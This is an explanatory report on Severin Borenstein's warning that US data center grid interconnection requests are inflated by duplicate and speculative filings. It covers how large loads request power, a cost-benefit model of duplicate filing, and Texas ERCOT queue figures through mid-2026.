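# Severin Borenstein's warning that data center grid requests are inflated

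## What Borenstein said in Aspen

In August 2026 Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that pending requests to connect data centers to the grid overstate real demand, because developers file duplicate requests for the same intended data center with several utilities. He also said that the remaining demand is still more than the grid can soon supply. To connect a data center to the grid in the United States, a developer has to file an interconnection request, usually with the local electric utility, and the request joins a queue. Data centers that train and run artificial intelligence use a great deal of electricity. Utilities class them as large loads, a category that generally covers customers needing tens of megawatts or more (the threshold in Texas is 75).

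Borenstein is a professor at Berkeley's Haas School of Business and faculty director of its Energy Institute. He studies electricity markets and has helped oversee them. His biography, USEA's *Severin Borenstein*, lists a seat from 1997 to 2003 on the board of the California Power Exchange, a wholesale electricity market. In 2019 he joined the board of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. The other governors made him chair for 2025, according to California ISO's *Severin Borenstein elected ISO Board of Governors Chair* (2024), and he was still voting there in July 2026, a month before the talk. So when he said that grid operators know their queues are inflated, he was speaking partly about his own colleagues, but neither press account of the talk mentions him citing California's figures.

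### The talk and the accounts of it

Borenstein spoke on the morning of Monday, August 17, 2026, at the Aspen Forum in Colorado, a technology policy meeting held from August 16 to 18. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, has run the forum since 2010 for people from government, industry and universities. The institute's announcement, *FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson Sits Down with CNBC's Brian Sullivan* (2026), gave Borenstein's subject as AI's growing electricity demand and what it means for the grid and for household bills. A panel on the same question followed, and the institute's *TPI Aspen Forum 2026* (2026) lists Marsden Hanna, Google's head of sustainability and energy policy, among the panelists.

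Two trade publications covered the talk. Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), published August 20, gives the fuller account but paraphrases Borenstein without quoting him. Daneman's *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints* (2026), published two days earlier in the newsletter Communications Daily, covers him more briefly but does quote him. The institute has since posted video of the forum on YouTube. The summary below draws on the two press accounts, not the video, so most of the wording is a reporter's.

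The accounts differ on who described the duplicate requests and how common they are. In Broadband Breakfast, Borenstein says that developers file duplicates "routinely". Daneman credits the remark about identical requests to Hanna, who said that it happens in some cases. Both men may well have raised it, since they spoke at the same event on the same subject. Neither account gives a count of duplicate requests.

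### Power, energy and who runs the grid

In an interconnection request, a customer asks for a certain amount of power, which is the rate at which it draws electricity. Power is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, puts the Stargate data center under construction in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 GW, about as much as 313,000 typical American family homes draw at peak.

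Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours. Data centers' share of national electricity use is a measure of energy. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports that share as roughly 4.5 percent now and 9.5 to 15 percent by the end of the decade. These percentages do not convert directly into the gigawatts of power requested in a grid queue.

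The most important number for planners is peak demand, the highest power that customers draw from a grid at any one moment. Engineers have to size the system for that peak rather than for average demand, according to ITIF's *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won’t Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026). Household demand varies with the weather and the time of day, but many data centers draw power more steadily, so they add more energy use per gigawatt of peak demand than most customers do. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) forecasts that national electricity use will grow by 5.7 percent a year over five years and peak demand by 3.7 percent. The consultancy thinks data centers' steady demand is probably part of the reason for the gap.

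Four kinds of organization influence what happens to a request. The utility delivers electricity within its territory, takes the application and builds the substation or line. A grid operator runs the transmission network and the wholesale market for a whole region. The two grid operators mentioned most often in this debate are PJM, which covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas.

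State regulators approve what utilities charge and on what terms. They can also set the rules for connecting to the grid, as the Texas commission did in September 2026, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, reports that FERC had identified problems with how grid operators handle large loads, and that FERC's David LaCerte said in June 2026 that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators did not find their own.

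### The argument

Borenstein began by describing how developers file requests in several utility territories without meaning to build in all of them, hoping to take power wherever it becomes available first. Each utility counts its request as a possible data center, so adding the queues together counts the same project several times.

He also said that utilities, grid operators and regulators all know the totals are too high, according to Broadband Breakfast. Daneman quotes him as saying that "everyone understands that's not a real number". The Rhodium Group, a research firm, likewise says that estimating data center demand from interconnection requests "leads to an overestimate". In a memo on its forecasting method, the California Energy Commission (2026), the state's energy agency, says it does not know how many proposed projects will ever be completed, so it builds several scenarios.

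Borenstein objects that public debate treats the queues as a forecast. This is the least supported part of his argument as reported. Neither account names anyone who makes this mistake, and people at the same forum had publicly questioned the numbers a year earlier. His claim may still be a fair description of headlines and political speeches, but it is hard to check.

Finally, Borenstein argued that utilities cannot meet near-term demand, whatever the true size of the queue, because they cannot get enough equipment to build the new capacity. Daneman gives the period as the next three years.

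This step does not depend on the earlier ones. Suppose a region has 10 GW of requests in its queue, of which 3 GW is real, and utilities can add only 1 GW in time. The queue overstates demand more than threefold, yet the region is still 2 GW short. An inflated queue and a real shortage can therefore exist together, and evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. Relating the two would require an estimate of how much of the requested power is real, and neither account reports Borenstein giving one.

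Borenstein said that forecasts of internet-driven electricity demand in the late 1990s were far too high because computing became so much more efficient. He said the market selloff in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a cheaply built AI model, showed that investors doubt today's forecasts too. He also noted that Ohio regulators approved 12-year contracts for large customers, and that FERC has pressed PJM to get utilities to sign long contracts before they commit to new capacity. Texas, he added, went from trying to attract data centers to pausing new ones, with requests totaling more than five times the grid's peak. He estimated that the surge in demand has already added 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to retail prices in PJM.

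### How unusual the demand is

Borenstein also called the demand unprecedented, but the two accounts leave some doubt about what he meant. Daneman has him saying that projected demand exceeds the spread of air conditioning in the 1950s and, in the next sentence, that the number is not real. Broadband Breakfast reports that he called the growth now under way larger than both the spread of air conditioning and the nuclear power forecasts of the late 1960s. His later writing points to the much stronger claim, that actual growth is unprecedented. In a November 30 post, Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), he wrote of the "unparalleled speed and magnitude of this electricity demand shock".

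Economists disagree about AI's demand for electricity, and the forum had hosted that debate the year before. Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Debate Whether AI Energy Demand Is a New Crisis* (2025) describes an August 2025 panel on which Frank Wolak, an economist at Stanford, said that AI demand was "fundamentally not much different" from earlier growth. He pointed out that US electricity use had risen by about 7 percent a year from 1900 to 1970, which doubles consumption roughly every ten years. He thought that cleaning up the grid was a bigger challenge than expanding it. He also made a point similar to Borenstein's, that everybody forecasts a lot of demand and many projects never materialize.

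Hanna, the same Google executive who spoke in 2026, took the other side. He described very large potential additions to the system and cited a national five-year forecast that had tripled in a year, to 128 GW. Marty Hopkins, a lawyer at Wilkinson Barker Knauer, agreed that the scale was new. Her example was Texas, where peak demand reached 85.5 GW in August 2023 and was forecast, even after adjustments, to reach 145 GW by 2031.

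Part of this disagreement is over whether to measure growth in percentages or gigawatts. Wolak has a strong case in percentage terms, since even the 5.7 percent a year in the Grid Strategies report is below the 7 percent that the country sustained for seven decades. The comparison in gigawatts favors Hanna and Hopkins, because one percent of today's grid is far more power than one percent of the 1950 grid. National averages also don't show where the new demand is concentrated. Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told the same panel that data centers would account for at most a quarter of new US demand by 2030, but that they cluster in states such as Virginia and Texas. Grid Strategies later put data centers' share of five-year growth at about 55 percent, but that figure comes from utilities' own forecasts, and how far to trust those is part of the dispute.

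In 2026, Borenstein shared both Wolak's doubt that developers will build what they ask for and Hanna's view that the growth has no real precedent. Hanna's position had also shifted a little by then, and he told the forum that "there's a lot of speculation in the market".

### Three reasons a queue can exceed later demand

Hanna used the word "speculation" right after his remark about identical requests, and people in the industry often conflate the two. Distinguishing them is useful because duplicates are only one of three reasons a queue can be larger than the demand that follows.

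Suppose a developer wants to build one 300 MW data center and files requests for it with three utilities. Their queues now include 900 MW for a project that will use at most 300 MW. Nothing looks wrong to any one utility, because each has only one request, and that request might go ahead. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, found that developers have an incentive to duplicate requests for the same facility in different jurisdictions, and cited industry reports that they were doing so.

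A speculative request has no firm land, financing or customer behind it. The applicant may have filed only once, hoping that a place in the queue will attract a tenant. If no tenant comes, the 300 MW of demand never appears. A request can be both speculative and a duplicate. Utilities and regulators have started to act against such filings with deposits, minimum payments and other terms for large loads. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that public backlash, shifting state policies and the way utilities make their profits are complicating the effort.

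Real projects can also fall short. A developer may have the site and the money and intend to build, but the data center opens two years late, draws 200 MW instead of the 300 requested, or is canceled. Skilled labor and equipment are scarce, and local opposition has grown. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes these pressures as a threat even to high-profile projects backed by big technology companies. E3 (2025), an energy consultancy, gives the example of Georgia Power, whose expected large-load additions fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its pipeline. Staff attributed the shortfall to "lower materialization rates, project cancellations, and delays".

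The distinction matters for planning because the surplus copies of a duplicated request will never need power, while a delayed project will need it later. If a planner strikes out both, the grid may be short of power when the delayed project opens.

It also affects what counts as evidence for Borenstein. According to the E3 paper, requests to AEP Ohio, a utility, fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after state regulators approved new terms for data centers. The drop fits his account and supports the general claim that requests overstate demand. But the totals do not show how much of the missing 17 GW was duplicates, how much was speculation, and how much was real projects whose developers balked at the terms or went to another state. Showing that duplicates are the cause would require evidence about the duplicates themselves.

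## How data centers request power and why they file several requests

Developers can file duplicate requests cheaply because they commit most of their money late in the process of getting power. The details vary by utility. ESIG's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), a report by an association of grid engineers, found that many utilities still use ad hoc procedures not designed for customers this big. But the main steps are similar in most places.

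### From inquiry to full load

A developer usually starts with an inquiry, which can be made online at Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia. The company's *Data Center Requests* page has a map for checking whether a site lies in its territory and a form for requesting a call from its data center team. The developer has promised nothing at this stage and can drop the idea at no cost.

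The application is more specific, giving the proposed location, the number of megawatts, the voltage and the date when the developer wants power, according to RMI, an energy research organization. El Paso Electric (2025), which serves far west Texas and part of southern New Mexico, also requires a deposit toward its studies and then holds a meeting to discuss their scope. Some utilities want evidence that the developer controls the site. Under ESIG's definition of site control, an option to buy or lease the land is enough, so the developer doesn't have to own it. A developer that withdraws at this stage loses no more than the deposit and the price of the option.

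El Paso Electric then studies the request in two rounds. Its engineers first check whether a new load at that location could make the system unstable. If the applicant decides to continue after seeing the result, the engineers study in more detail the load's effect on the grid, the equipment it would need and the rough cost of that equipment. CPS Energy, San Antonio's utility, charges fees for this kind of analysis. Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, bills applicants for the staff time it spends vetting them, the trade publication Utility Dive reported in May 2025. The developer can still withdraw after the studies, and by then it knows how soon the utility it applied to could deliver power and at what price.

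A developer faces a large commitment only when it signs a service agreement. Utilities do not ask for one at the start, as London Economics International points out. The developer first learns what any new substation would cost and when it could be ready, and then decides whether to sign. The agreement sets how much power the customer may draw, and it often requires payment for a minimum share of that power whether or not the customer uses it. The utility may also ask for financial security, which is cash or a guarantee that it can draw on if the customer leaves. Quitting after signing can be expensive, depending on the contract.

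The developer builds the data center and the utility builds the substation and lines, on separate schedules. In most of Texas the utility generally starts once it has the signed agreements, the security and the customer's notice to proceed, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). The utility's part usually takes longer. In *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) put the design and construction of a data center at six to twelve months and the transmission projects that serve it at five to ten years. London Economics International allows two to three years for the data center, including permits, which is still shorter than the transmission estimate.

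A finished data center still needs permission to draw power from the grid. Until December 2025, ERCOT's conditions included completed grid studies and a check on whether the site would stay connected through brief voltage disturbances. ERCOT set no deadline for customers to start drawing power, so a developer with approved studies could wait.

After a data center first receives power, its demand rises in steps. ERCOT now requires a plan that lists each increase and its date, and some increases have to wait for new transmission equipment. Data centers can take years to reach full capacity (Kahrl and Frick, *Speed to Power*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026). During that time, the customer can still stop short of the amount it requested or close the site, at a cost that depends on the minimum payment in its contract.

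Utilities and grid operators also differ in how early they add a project to the queue, and in Texas this happened very early. The Texas Tribune reported in June 2026 that companies only had to fill out an information form to get in line. ERCOT describes a slightly more demanding process from 2022 to 2025. The developer applied to the local transmission utility, which typically collected a processing fee and asked for details such as peak demand and starting date. Once the utility had what it needed, it notified ERCOT, which gave the project an identification number and scheduled a first meeting. Neither account mentions proof of land, financing or a tenant as a condition of entry. In late 2025, ERCOT had not yet received a completed study for most of the large loads in the queue. By March 2026 the queue held more than 410 GW, according to ESIG.

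The data center pipeline of Evergy, a utility in Kansas and Missouri, could accurately be put at 3 GW or at more than 14 GW, depending on how firm a commitment must be to count. In August 2026 Evergy had 3 GW of signed large-load contracts, Utility Dive reported. It was in advanced talks over another 1 or 2 GW with customers who had acquired land or land rights and signed letters of agreement. Projects totaling well over 10 GW more had not yet entered its active queue.

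### Why duplicates are hard to see

Kahrl and Frick found that there is no national register of requests to draw power and that most utilities do not publish their own queues. ERCOT publishes monthly figures, but its chart groups the megawatts by stage of progress, so readers can't tell from it whether two requests are for the same data center.

Power plants go through a more open process than data centers. A company that wants to connect a plant to the transmission grid generally applies through a standard procedure and joins a formal queue. Under FERC's rules for large power plants, the transmission company posts a list of pending requests with the size, county and connection point of each. The list can omit the applicant's name until it signs an agreement, but outsiders can still follow a project until it is built or withdrawn. Latitude Media reported in late 2025 that requests to draw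 power from the grid have no such standard transparency rules.

Part of the reason is historical. Utilities used to connect new customers one at a time. Demand grew slowly and was fairly spread out, so it mattered little that nobody had settled who should regulate the process. According to Kahrl and Frick, only three of the country's seven grid operators had a procedure for large loads as of February 2026, and FERC had declined to write a standard one. A large data center may also connect to a local distribution system or directly to the transmission grid, and different organizations may handle the two kinds of request.

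Developers don't want to alert competitors or local opponents, so they and their agents work through vaguely named companies and non-disclosure agreements, Utility Dive reported. Two utilities comparing their lists might see two unfamiliar company names and not know that the same firm owns both. The secrecy can extend to signed deals. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, a 2026 law review article by Wiseman and McHale, mentions that some of Meta's agreements with the utility Entergy to power a $10 billion data center in Louisiana came with non-disclosure agreements.

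Developers can't see much of the queue either. ERCOT invites a developer to the first meeting about its project, but the developer's staff have to leave when the discussion turns to confidential information. The developer may therefore be unable to find out who else is requesting power nearby, even though a neighbor's project can change the result of the developer's own study.

The applicant is also often not the company that will use the data center. The proposals near Minneapolis and St. Paul include three 500 MW schemes from Tract, a company that prepares land for data centers. A land company can apply for power and offer the site to several technology companies, each of which may also be considering other sites that have their own applications. Meta's former energy strategy director said that technology companies were "getting the same project bid into them multiple times", according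 to London Economics International. An executive at Williams, a gas pipeline company, described double and triple counting that arises because different firms develop different pieces of one project. Each of those firms may have filed only once, so they could all truthfully tell a utility that they had not filed elsewhere.

In April 2025 a group of public interest organizations told FERC that PJM, a grid operator that covers many utilities, had no way to check whether a data center proposed in Exelon's territory had also been proposed in Dominion's. Both proposals could end up in PJM's demand forecast. The organizations cited Stephen Bennett, a PJM manager, who had said that data center companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations". PJM has since planned to have its transmission owners ask customers about duplicates, and a 2025 Texas law makes large customers disclose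 similar requests within the state. Both measures depend on the applicant's answer, and the Texas law wouldn't reveal a request in another state.

Even a complete public list wouldn't show whether some requests are duplicates, because that depends partly on what the developer intends. A developer with two 300 MW requests might plan to build only the one that gets power first, or to build both if both get power and it finds enough tenants. It may not have decided yet.

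### What one more filing is worth

A simple model shows how low filing costs can produce a very large queue. Suppose a developer wants one data center and can file for it with any number of utilities. Each utility has the same probability *p* of delivering power in time, independently of the others. If the developer files *n* requests, they all fail with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

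The *n*th request helps only if it succeeds and all the earlier ones fail. If getting power in time is worth *V* to the developer, that request adds an expected *V*·*p*·(1−*p*)^(*n*−1), where *p* is each request's chance of success. The developer keeps filing as long as this is at least *c*, the cost of one more request.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The project needs 300 MW, power in time is worth $200 million, and each utility has a 20 percent chance of delivering it. The first filing is then worth $40 million and the second $32 million, and each further one is worth a fifth less than the one before. The developer files until the next request would cost more than it is worth:

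| Cost of each filing | Requests filed | Total in the queues | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 27 | 8,100 MW | 99.8% |
| $5 million | 10 | 3,000 MW | 89% |
| $20 million | 4 | 1,200 MW | 59% |

With 27 requests, an average of 5.4 utilities could deliver in time, and the developer would use one of them. Charging $20 million per filing removes most of the excess, but the queues still hold four times the power the project needs. It also leaves a developer who really wants to build with a 41 percent chance of getting nothing, compared with almost no chance when filing is cheap. A high fee can therefore stop real projects as well as surplus requests.

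The value of *V* is a guess, but the lowest filing cost in the table is close to actual filing costs. The 2025 Texas law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000, and Powell and colleagues report that ERCOT had adopted a refundable study deposit of only $14,000 for projects above 75 MW. The project's size isn't extreme either. *Large computational load growth*, a Duke University master's project (Cowie-Haskell, 2025), cites a survey of 25 utilities in which 60 percent had requests for more than 500 MW. Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility commissioner, made the same argument to Utility Dive, saying "you'll buy queue positions all day long" when a place in the queue costs less than the chance of needing it is worth.

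In the model, scarcer power also leads the developer to file more duplicate requests over a wide range. If each filing costs $5 million, the developer files 5 requests when a utility has a 50 percent chance of being able to deliver, 10 when the chance is 20 percent, and 14 when it is 5 percent. Below 2.5 percent, even the first filing isn't worth the money. The shortage that Borenstein describes may therefore be one cause of the inflated queues.

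The model leaves out several things, some of which would reduce the number of filings. Delays at different utilities are not independent. If transformers are scarce nationally, the shortage that delays one utility will probably delay the next, so a second request is worth less as insurance. It is worth nothing if all the utilities succeed or fail together. Sites are also limited, because each request needs land and a fast internet connection, and few developers could find 27 equally good places for a 300 MW data center.

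A refundable deposit discourages duplicate requests less than a nonrefundable fee of the same size. A developer that gets its $5 million back after a year loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere, which is $0.4 million at 8 percent. That cost leads to 21 filings in the model, compared with 10 when the developer loses the full $5 million. How well a deposit discourages duplicates therefore depends on when the developer can get it back as well as on its size.

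The model also treats *p* as fixed, but additional requests can lower it. Powell and colleagues describe applicants who drop out after their studies, forcing the utility to redo its analysis and delaying the other projects in the queue. Longer delays lower every developer's chance of getting power in time, which gives each one a reason to file more requests. A developer who adds a request bears only a small part of the delay it causes.

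### The same behavior in other queues

Manufacturers face a similar problem, which Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called shortage gaming in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997). If a manufacturer can fill only half of its orders and gives each buyer half of what it asked for, a buyer who needs 100 units and expects this will order 200. When the shortage ends, the extra orders disappear, and the manufacturer finds that it has misjudged demand. The paper also includes an example closer to the data center case. During perceived shortages of computer memory chips in the 1980s, buyers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and canceled the others.

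Utilities ration differently from the manufacturer in the first example. Some study requests one at a time in the order they arrive, so a developer gains more by asking early than by asking for extra megawatts. This encourages developers to file before securing land or a tenant, which leads to speculative requests as well as duplicates. Cancellations are also harder for utilities to recover from. A chip maker can try to sell the chips to somebody else, but a utility can't easily find another buyer for a substation built for one customer.

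The queues for power plants are a closer comparison. Powell and colleagues report that speculation is common there too, for the similar reason that developers often do not know what a connection will cost or when they will get it. Those queues are public, yet the speculation persists. This suggests that a public register of load requests would not by itself stop developers from filing duplicates, although it would help researchers and planners count them. Kahrl and Frick are somewhat more hopeful about publishing data on how long connections take and what they cost. They think this could reduce speculative requests, because developers would have less need to file just to find out.

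Duplicate requests may also be spread over a wider area for data centers than for power plants. A wind farm needs a windy site and a gas plant needs fuel, which limits where their developers can apply. A data center can serve its users from almost anywhere with reliable power and a fast internet connection, so its developer can file requests with utilities in many states. Those utilities and their regulators have little reason to talk to each other.

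### How developers and utilities see it

For a developer, applying in several places is ordinary diligence. Any company planning an expensive building compares sites first, and it has more reason to do so as the wait for power gets longer and less certain. According to Powell and colleagues, one veteran developer recalled that a few years ago his company could get electricity almost anywhere in the country within a year. He was selling space to customers two or three years before completion, while the grid work for a new site could take five to seven years or more. A developer in that position who files only one request risks having no power for the customers it has already signed.

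Large, experienced companies do this too. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs the grid software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google each propose several times more projects than they are likely to need. She attributed this to uncertainty about power and permits at any given site. Powell and colleagues, who work for a government laboratory, also call the incentives behind speculative requests rational.

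Cowie-Haskell describes data center companies sending requests to utilities in several regions to learn about cost and timing before they choose where to invest. Few utilities publish this information, so a developer may have no other way to get it. The model leaves out this motive, which would increase the number of filings because a developer can learn something even from a request that fails.

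The harm this does depends partly on the utility. Many utilities treat speculative inquiries as formal applications and spend time and money studying them, according to Powell and colleagues. If a utility counts a price inquiry as 300 MW of future demand, its own bookkeeping causes part of the inflation. Utilities could reduce that part by recording inquiries separately from applications, even if developers changed nothing.

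Utilities and their associations say developers often compare locations. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, told Utility Dive that developers are "shopping around both within your community and next door." A developer may therefore file requests for the same project in neighboring cities, and may also file for two sites within one city's territory. Kahrl and Frick confirm that customers sometimes file more than once with the same utility. Those duplicates should be the easiest to find if the applicant uses the same name each time.

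Developers had proposed at least 11 data center campuses since 2020 in or near the territory that Great River Energy's member cooperatives and Xcel Energy serve around Minneapolis and St. Paul, but only Meta's was under construction in early 2025. Zachary Ruzycki, who directs resource planning at Great River, said that some of the requests could be duplicates but that there was no good way to tell which. He also worried about spending staff time on projects that might never happen.

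The testimony that duplicates exist is fairly strong because it comes from sources with different interests, including a public power association, a PJM manager, a former Meta executive and a gas pipeline company. Much of it is quoted in a London Economics International report commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group. The report warns that customers could end up paying for unneeded power plants and pipelines, but the sources it quotes made their statements elsewhere and for their own purposes. They support Borenstein's claim that developers file duplicate requests, but none of them says how many, so their statements don't show whether duplicates make up a tenth of the queues or most of them.

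A utility that suspects a duplicate request can't ignore it, because utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory. Ruzycki said that in a sense it doesn't matter how real a project looks, because Great River has to find the power if the developer has the land and can build.

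## How much of the requested power gets built

Utilities have to plan for doubtful requests as well as solid ones, so they need to know how many lead to working data centers. Texas has the best evidence, because ERCOT keeps one queue for most of the state and also measures how much power the approved sites draw. In July 2026 those sites drew about 4.4 GW, according to ERCOT (2026), while the queue held more than 470 GW. That ratio, under 1 percent, understates how much of the queue is likely to be built, because developers had added more than half of the requested power in roughly the previous nine months, and few of them could have expected to be running already.

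### The Texas queue since 2024

The Texas Tribune reported that ERCOT was tracking 56 GW of large-load requests in September 2024 and 205 GW in October 2025. The total reached 226 GW in November, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Jeff Billo, ERCOT's vice president for interconnection, updates its board on the queue every few months. His *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026) put the total at about 410 GW in late March, and his next update put it at 438 GW.

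On August 19, 2026, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, gave a Texas House committee a breakdown of the queue as of July 28. Its categories add up to 498 GW (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, an August 3 press release from the Office of the Texas Governor (2026), gives a total of just over 474 GW. All the totals include crypto mines and factories, but data centers' share of the requested power rose from a little over 70 percent in October 2025 to about 90 percent in August 2026.

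| Date | Requests in ERCOT's queue | Multiple of the record peak at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 56 GW | 0.7 |
| October 2025 | 205 GW | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | 2.6 |
| Late March 2026 | 410 GW | 4.8 |
| Late May 2026 | 438 GW | 5.1 |
| July 28, 2026 | 498 GW | 5.5 |
| August 3, 2026 | 474 GW | 5.2 |

Until the summer of 2026, the record in the last column was 85,508 MW, set on August 10, 2023. On July 22, 2026, demand reached 91,134 MW by ERCOT's preliminary count, or 91,089 MW according to *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, an analysis by the energy research institute IEEFA. In August, demand exceeded the 2023 record on all but five days. Borenstein's remark that requests in Texas total more than five times the grid's peak is true for either record.

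The drop from 498 to 474 GW in six days probably comes from a difference in counting. Vegas's categories seem to include some sites that already draw power, and the governor's figure may exclude them or may be older.

The number of requests is in more doubt. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reported more than 1,800 projects in the queue, but Vegas's categories contain only 688. The smaller number is more plausible. ERCOT had just over 360 requests in October 2025 and received 198 more in the first quarter of 2026. The average request would be about 720 MW with 688 projects, which is closer to what individual Texas utilities report than the average of about 260 MW with 1,800. ERCOT also had 1,906 active requests from power plants at the end of July, so the larger number may have come from that queue.

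ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025, and developers filed nearly as many in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. The queue grew by 178 GW in those three months. ERCOT was then preparing to replace its project-by-project studies with Batch Zero, a single study of many large loads at once. This probably led some developers to file earlier. If so, part of the jump came from the rule change and is weak evidence of how many data centers developers meant to build.

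### How far the requests have advanced

In its monthly report for April 2026, ERCOT (2026) sorted the requests by stage:

| Stage | Power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to draw power but not operating | 3.2 GW | 1% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1% |

ERCOT knew very little about most of the 321 GW. According to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*, Billo told the board in June that ERCOT had only the megawatts, timing and basic location for many requests, and that some had no confirmed connection point. He thought some requests were speculative and others were stuck in utilities' backlogs.

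The "no studies" category also includes power that ERCOT has studied but not approved. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that these megawatts return to the category until someone finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels. If a developer asks for 500 MW and ERCOT approves 200, the other 300 count as having no studies. Some of the power listed as least advanced may therefore belong to developers whose requests were studied but exceeded what the grid could supply.

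The 5.9 GW listed as operating is larger than the 4.4 GW at the start of this section because ERCOT measures operation in two ways. The 5.9 GW figure adds up the most each site has ever drawn, while the 4.4 GW figure adds up the most each site drew in July. The sites mostly peak at similar times, so adding their individual peaks overstates what the grid must supply only slightly. In the March status update, the individual peaks added up to 3,883 MW and the highest combined draw was 3,801 MW.

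Approval has not led quickly to demand. By November 2025, ERCOT had approved 7.5 GW of large loads to draw power, and the sites were drawing just under 4.0 GW (ERCOT, 2025). By July 2026, approvals had risen to almost 9.5 GW, but the sites were drawing only 4.4 GW, or 46 percent of the approved amount. Some of the gap will close as new data centers install more equipment, but the totals don't show how much, if any, is permanent.

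Billo's second update listed another 3.9 GW of large loads expected to begin drawing power in the last quarter of 2026. In a presentation to state regulators on August 20, ERCOT (2026) listed about 2 GW more for the first quarter of 2027 and as much as 6.9 GW for the second. Those dates were already uncertain because ERCOT had stopped letting new data centers and crypto mines start up as a result of the governor's audit. It was holding back 17 sites that had completed every other step and planned to draw a combined 6.6 GW within five years. If they all do, they alone will more than double the power that large loads draw in Texas.

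ERCOT will use Batch Zero to decide how much power each project in the queue can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. To be eligible, a project needed an existing engineering study, and ERCOT had to receive a computer model of its electrical behavior by July 10. Vegas's breakdown shows 326 eligible projects with about 205 GW. Another 315 projects, with 274 GW, had no qualifying study, and 47, with 20 GW, had a study but sent no model.

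This removed about 59 percent of the requested power, but the remainder was still more than twice the record peak. It was also about double ERCOT's (2026) June prediction that roughly 100 GW or more would qualify. A study and a model are evidence that a developer has spent time and money on a site, which most developers in the queue couldn't show, but not that it has a tenant or will build. The count was also preliminary. ERCOT did not tell utilities which projects had conditionally qualified until September 3, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), and developers could dispute the result.

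### What utilities expect from their own customers

Exelon, a utility that serves parts of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has said that only 22 percent of its 65 GW pipeline through 2040, or about 14 GW, is likely to materialize. Tom Bailey, vice president of energy at the data center operator Flexential, cites the percentage in a POWER Magazine commentary, *Phantom Data Centers Didn’t Break the Power Grid*, but does not explain how Exelon arrived at it. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because it runs through 2040. Bailey also has an interest in the subject, because other companies' speculative requests compete with Flexential's for the same grid capacity.

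Bailey's other example is CenterPoint, the Houston utility, whose data center requests rose from 1 GW to 25 GW within 12 months. That rise doesn't show how much of the requested power is real. By July 2026, CenterPoint thought 14 GW was likely to be eligible for Batch Zero, according to Walton (2026), *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*. Dividing 14 by 25 would not give a reliable survival rate for the requests, because the two figures have different dates and may not cover the same projects.

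The utility AEP Texas reports contracted demand separately from requests. In its first-quarter 2026 results, it reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, 88 percent of it from data centers and crypto mines, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. AEP Texas also had 78 data center requests in its active pipeline, totaling 52 GW. It asks customers to prove that they control their site and have the financial capacity for the project, to provide construction money in advance, and to list overlapping requests.

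The 41 GW comes from a single utility, yet it is more than nine times what all approved large loads in ERCOT drew in July and about 45 percent of the grid's record peak. Either Texas will see an extraordinary amount of construction by 2030, or a contract with AEP Texas is weaker evidence of future construction than it sounds. AEP says the timing depends on the availability of resources.

Evergy's signed contracts cover roughly a fifth of its pipeline, and the resemblance to Exelon's 22 percent is probably a coincidence. Evergy counted contracts already signed, while Exelon predicted what its customers would eventually do. Evergy's share could still change, because some of its unsigned customers will sign later and some of its signed ones may cancel.

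### Counting construction instead of requests

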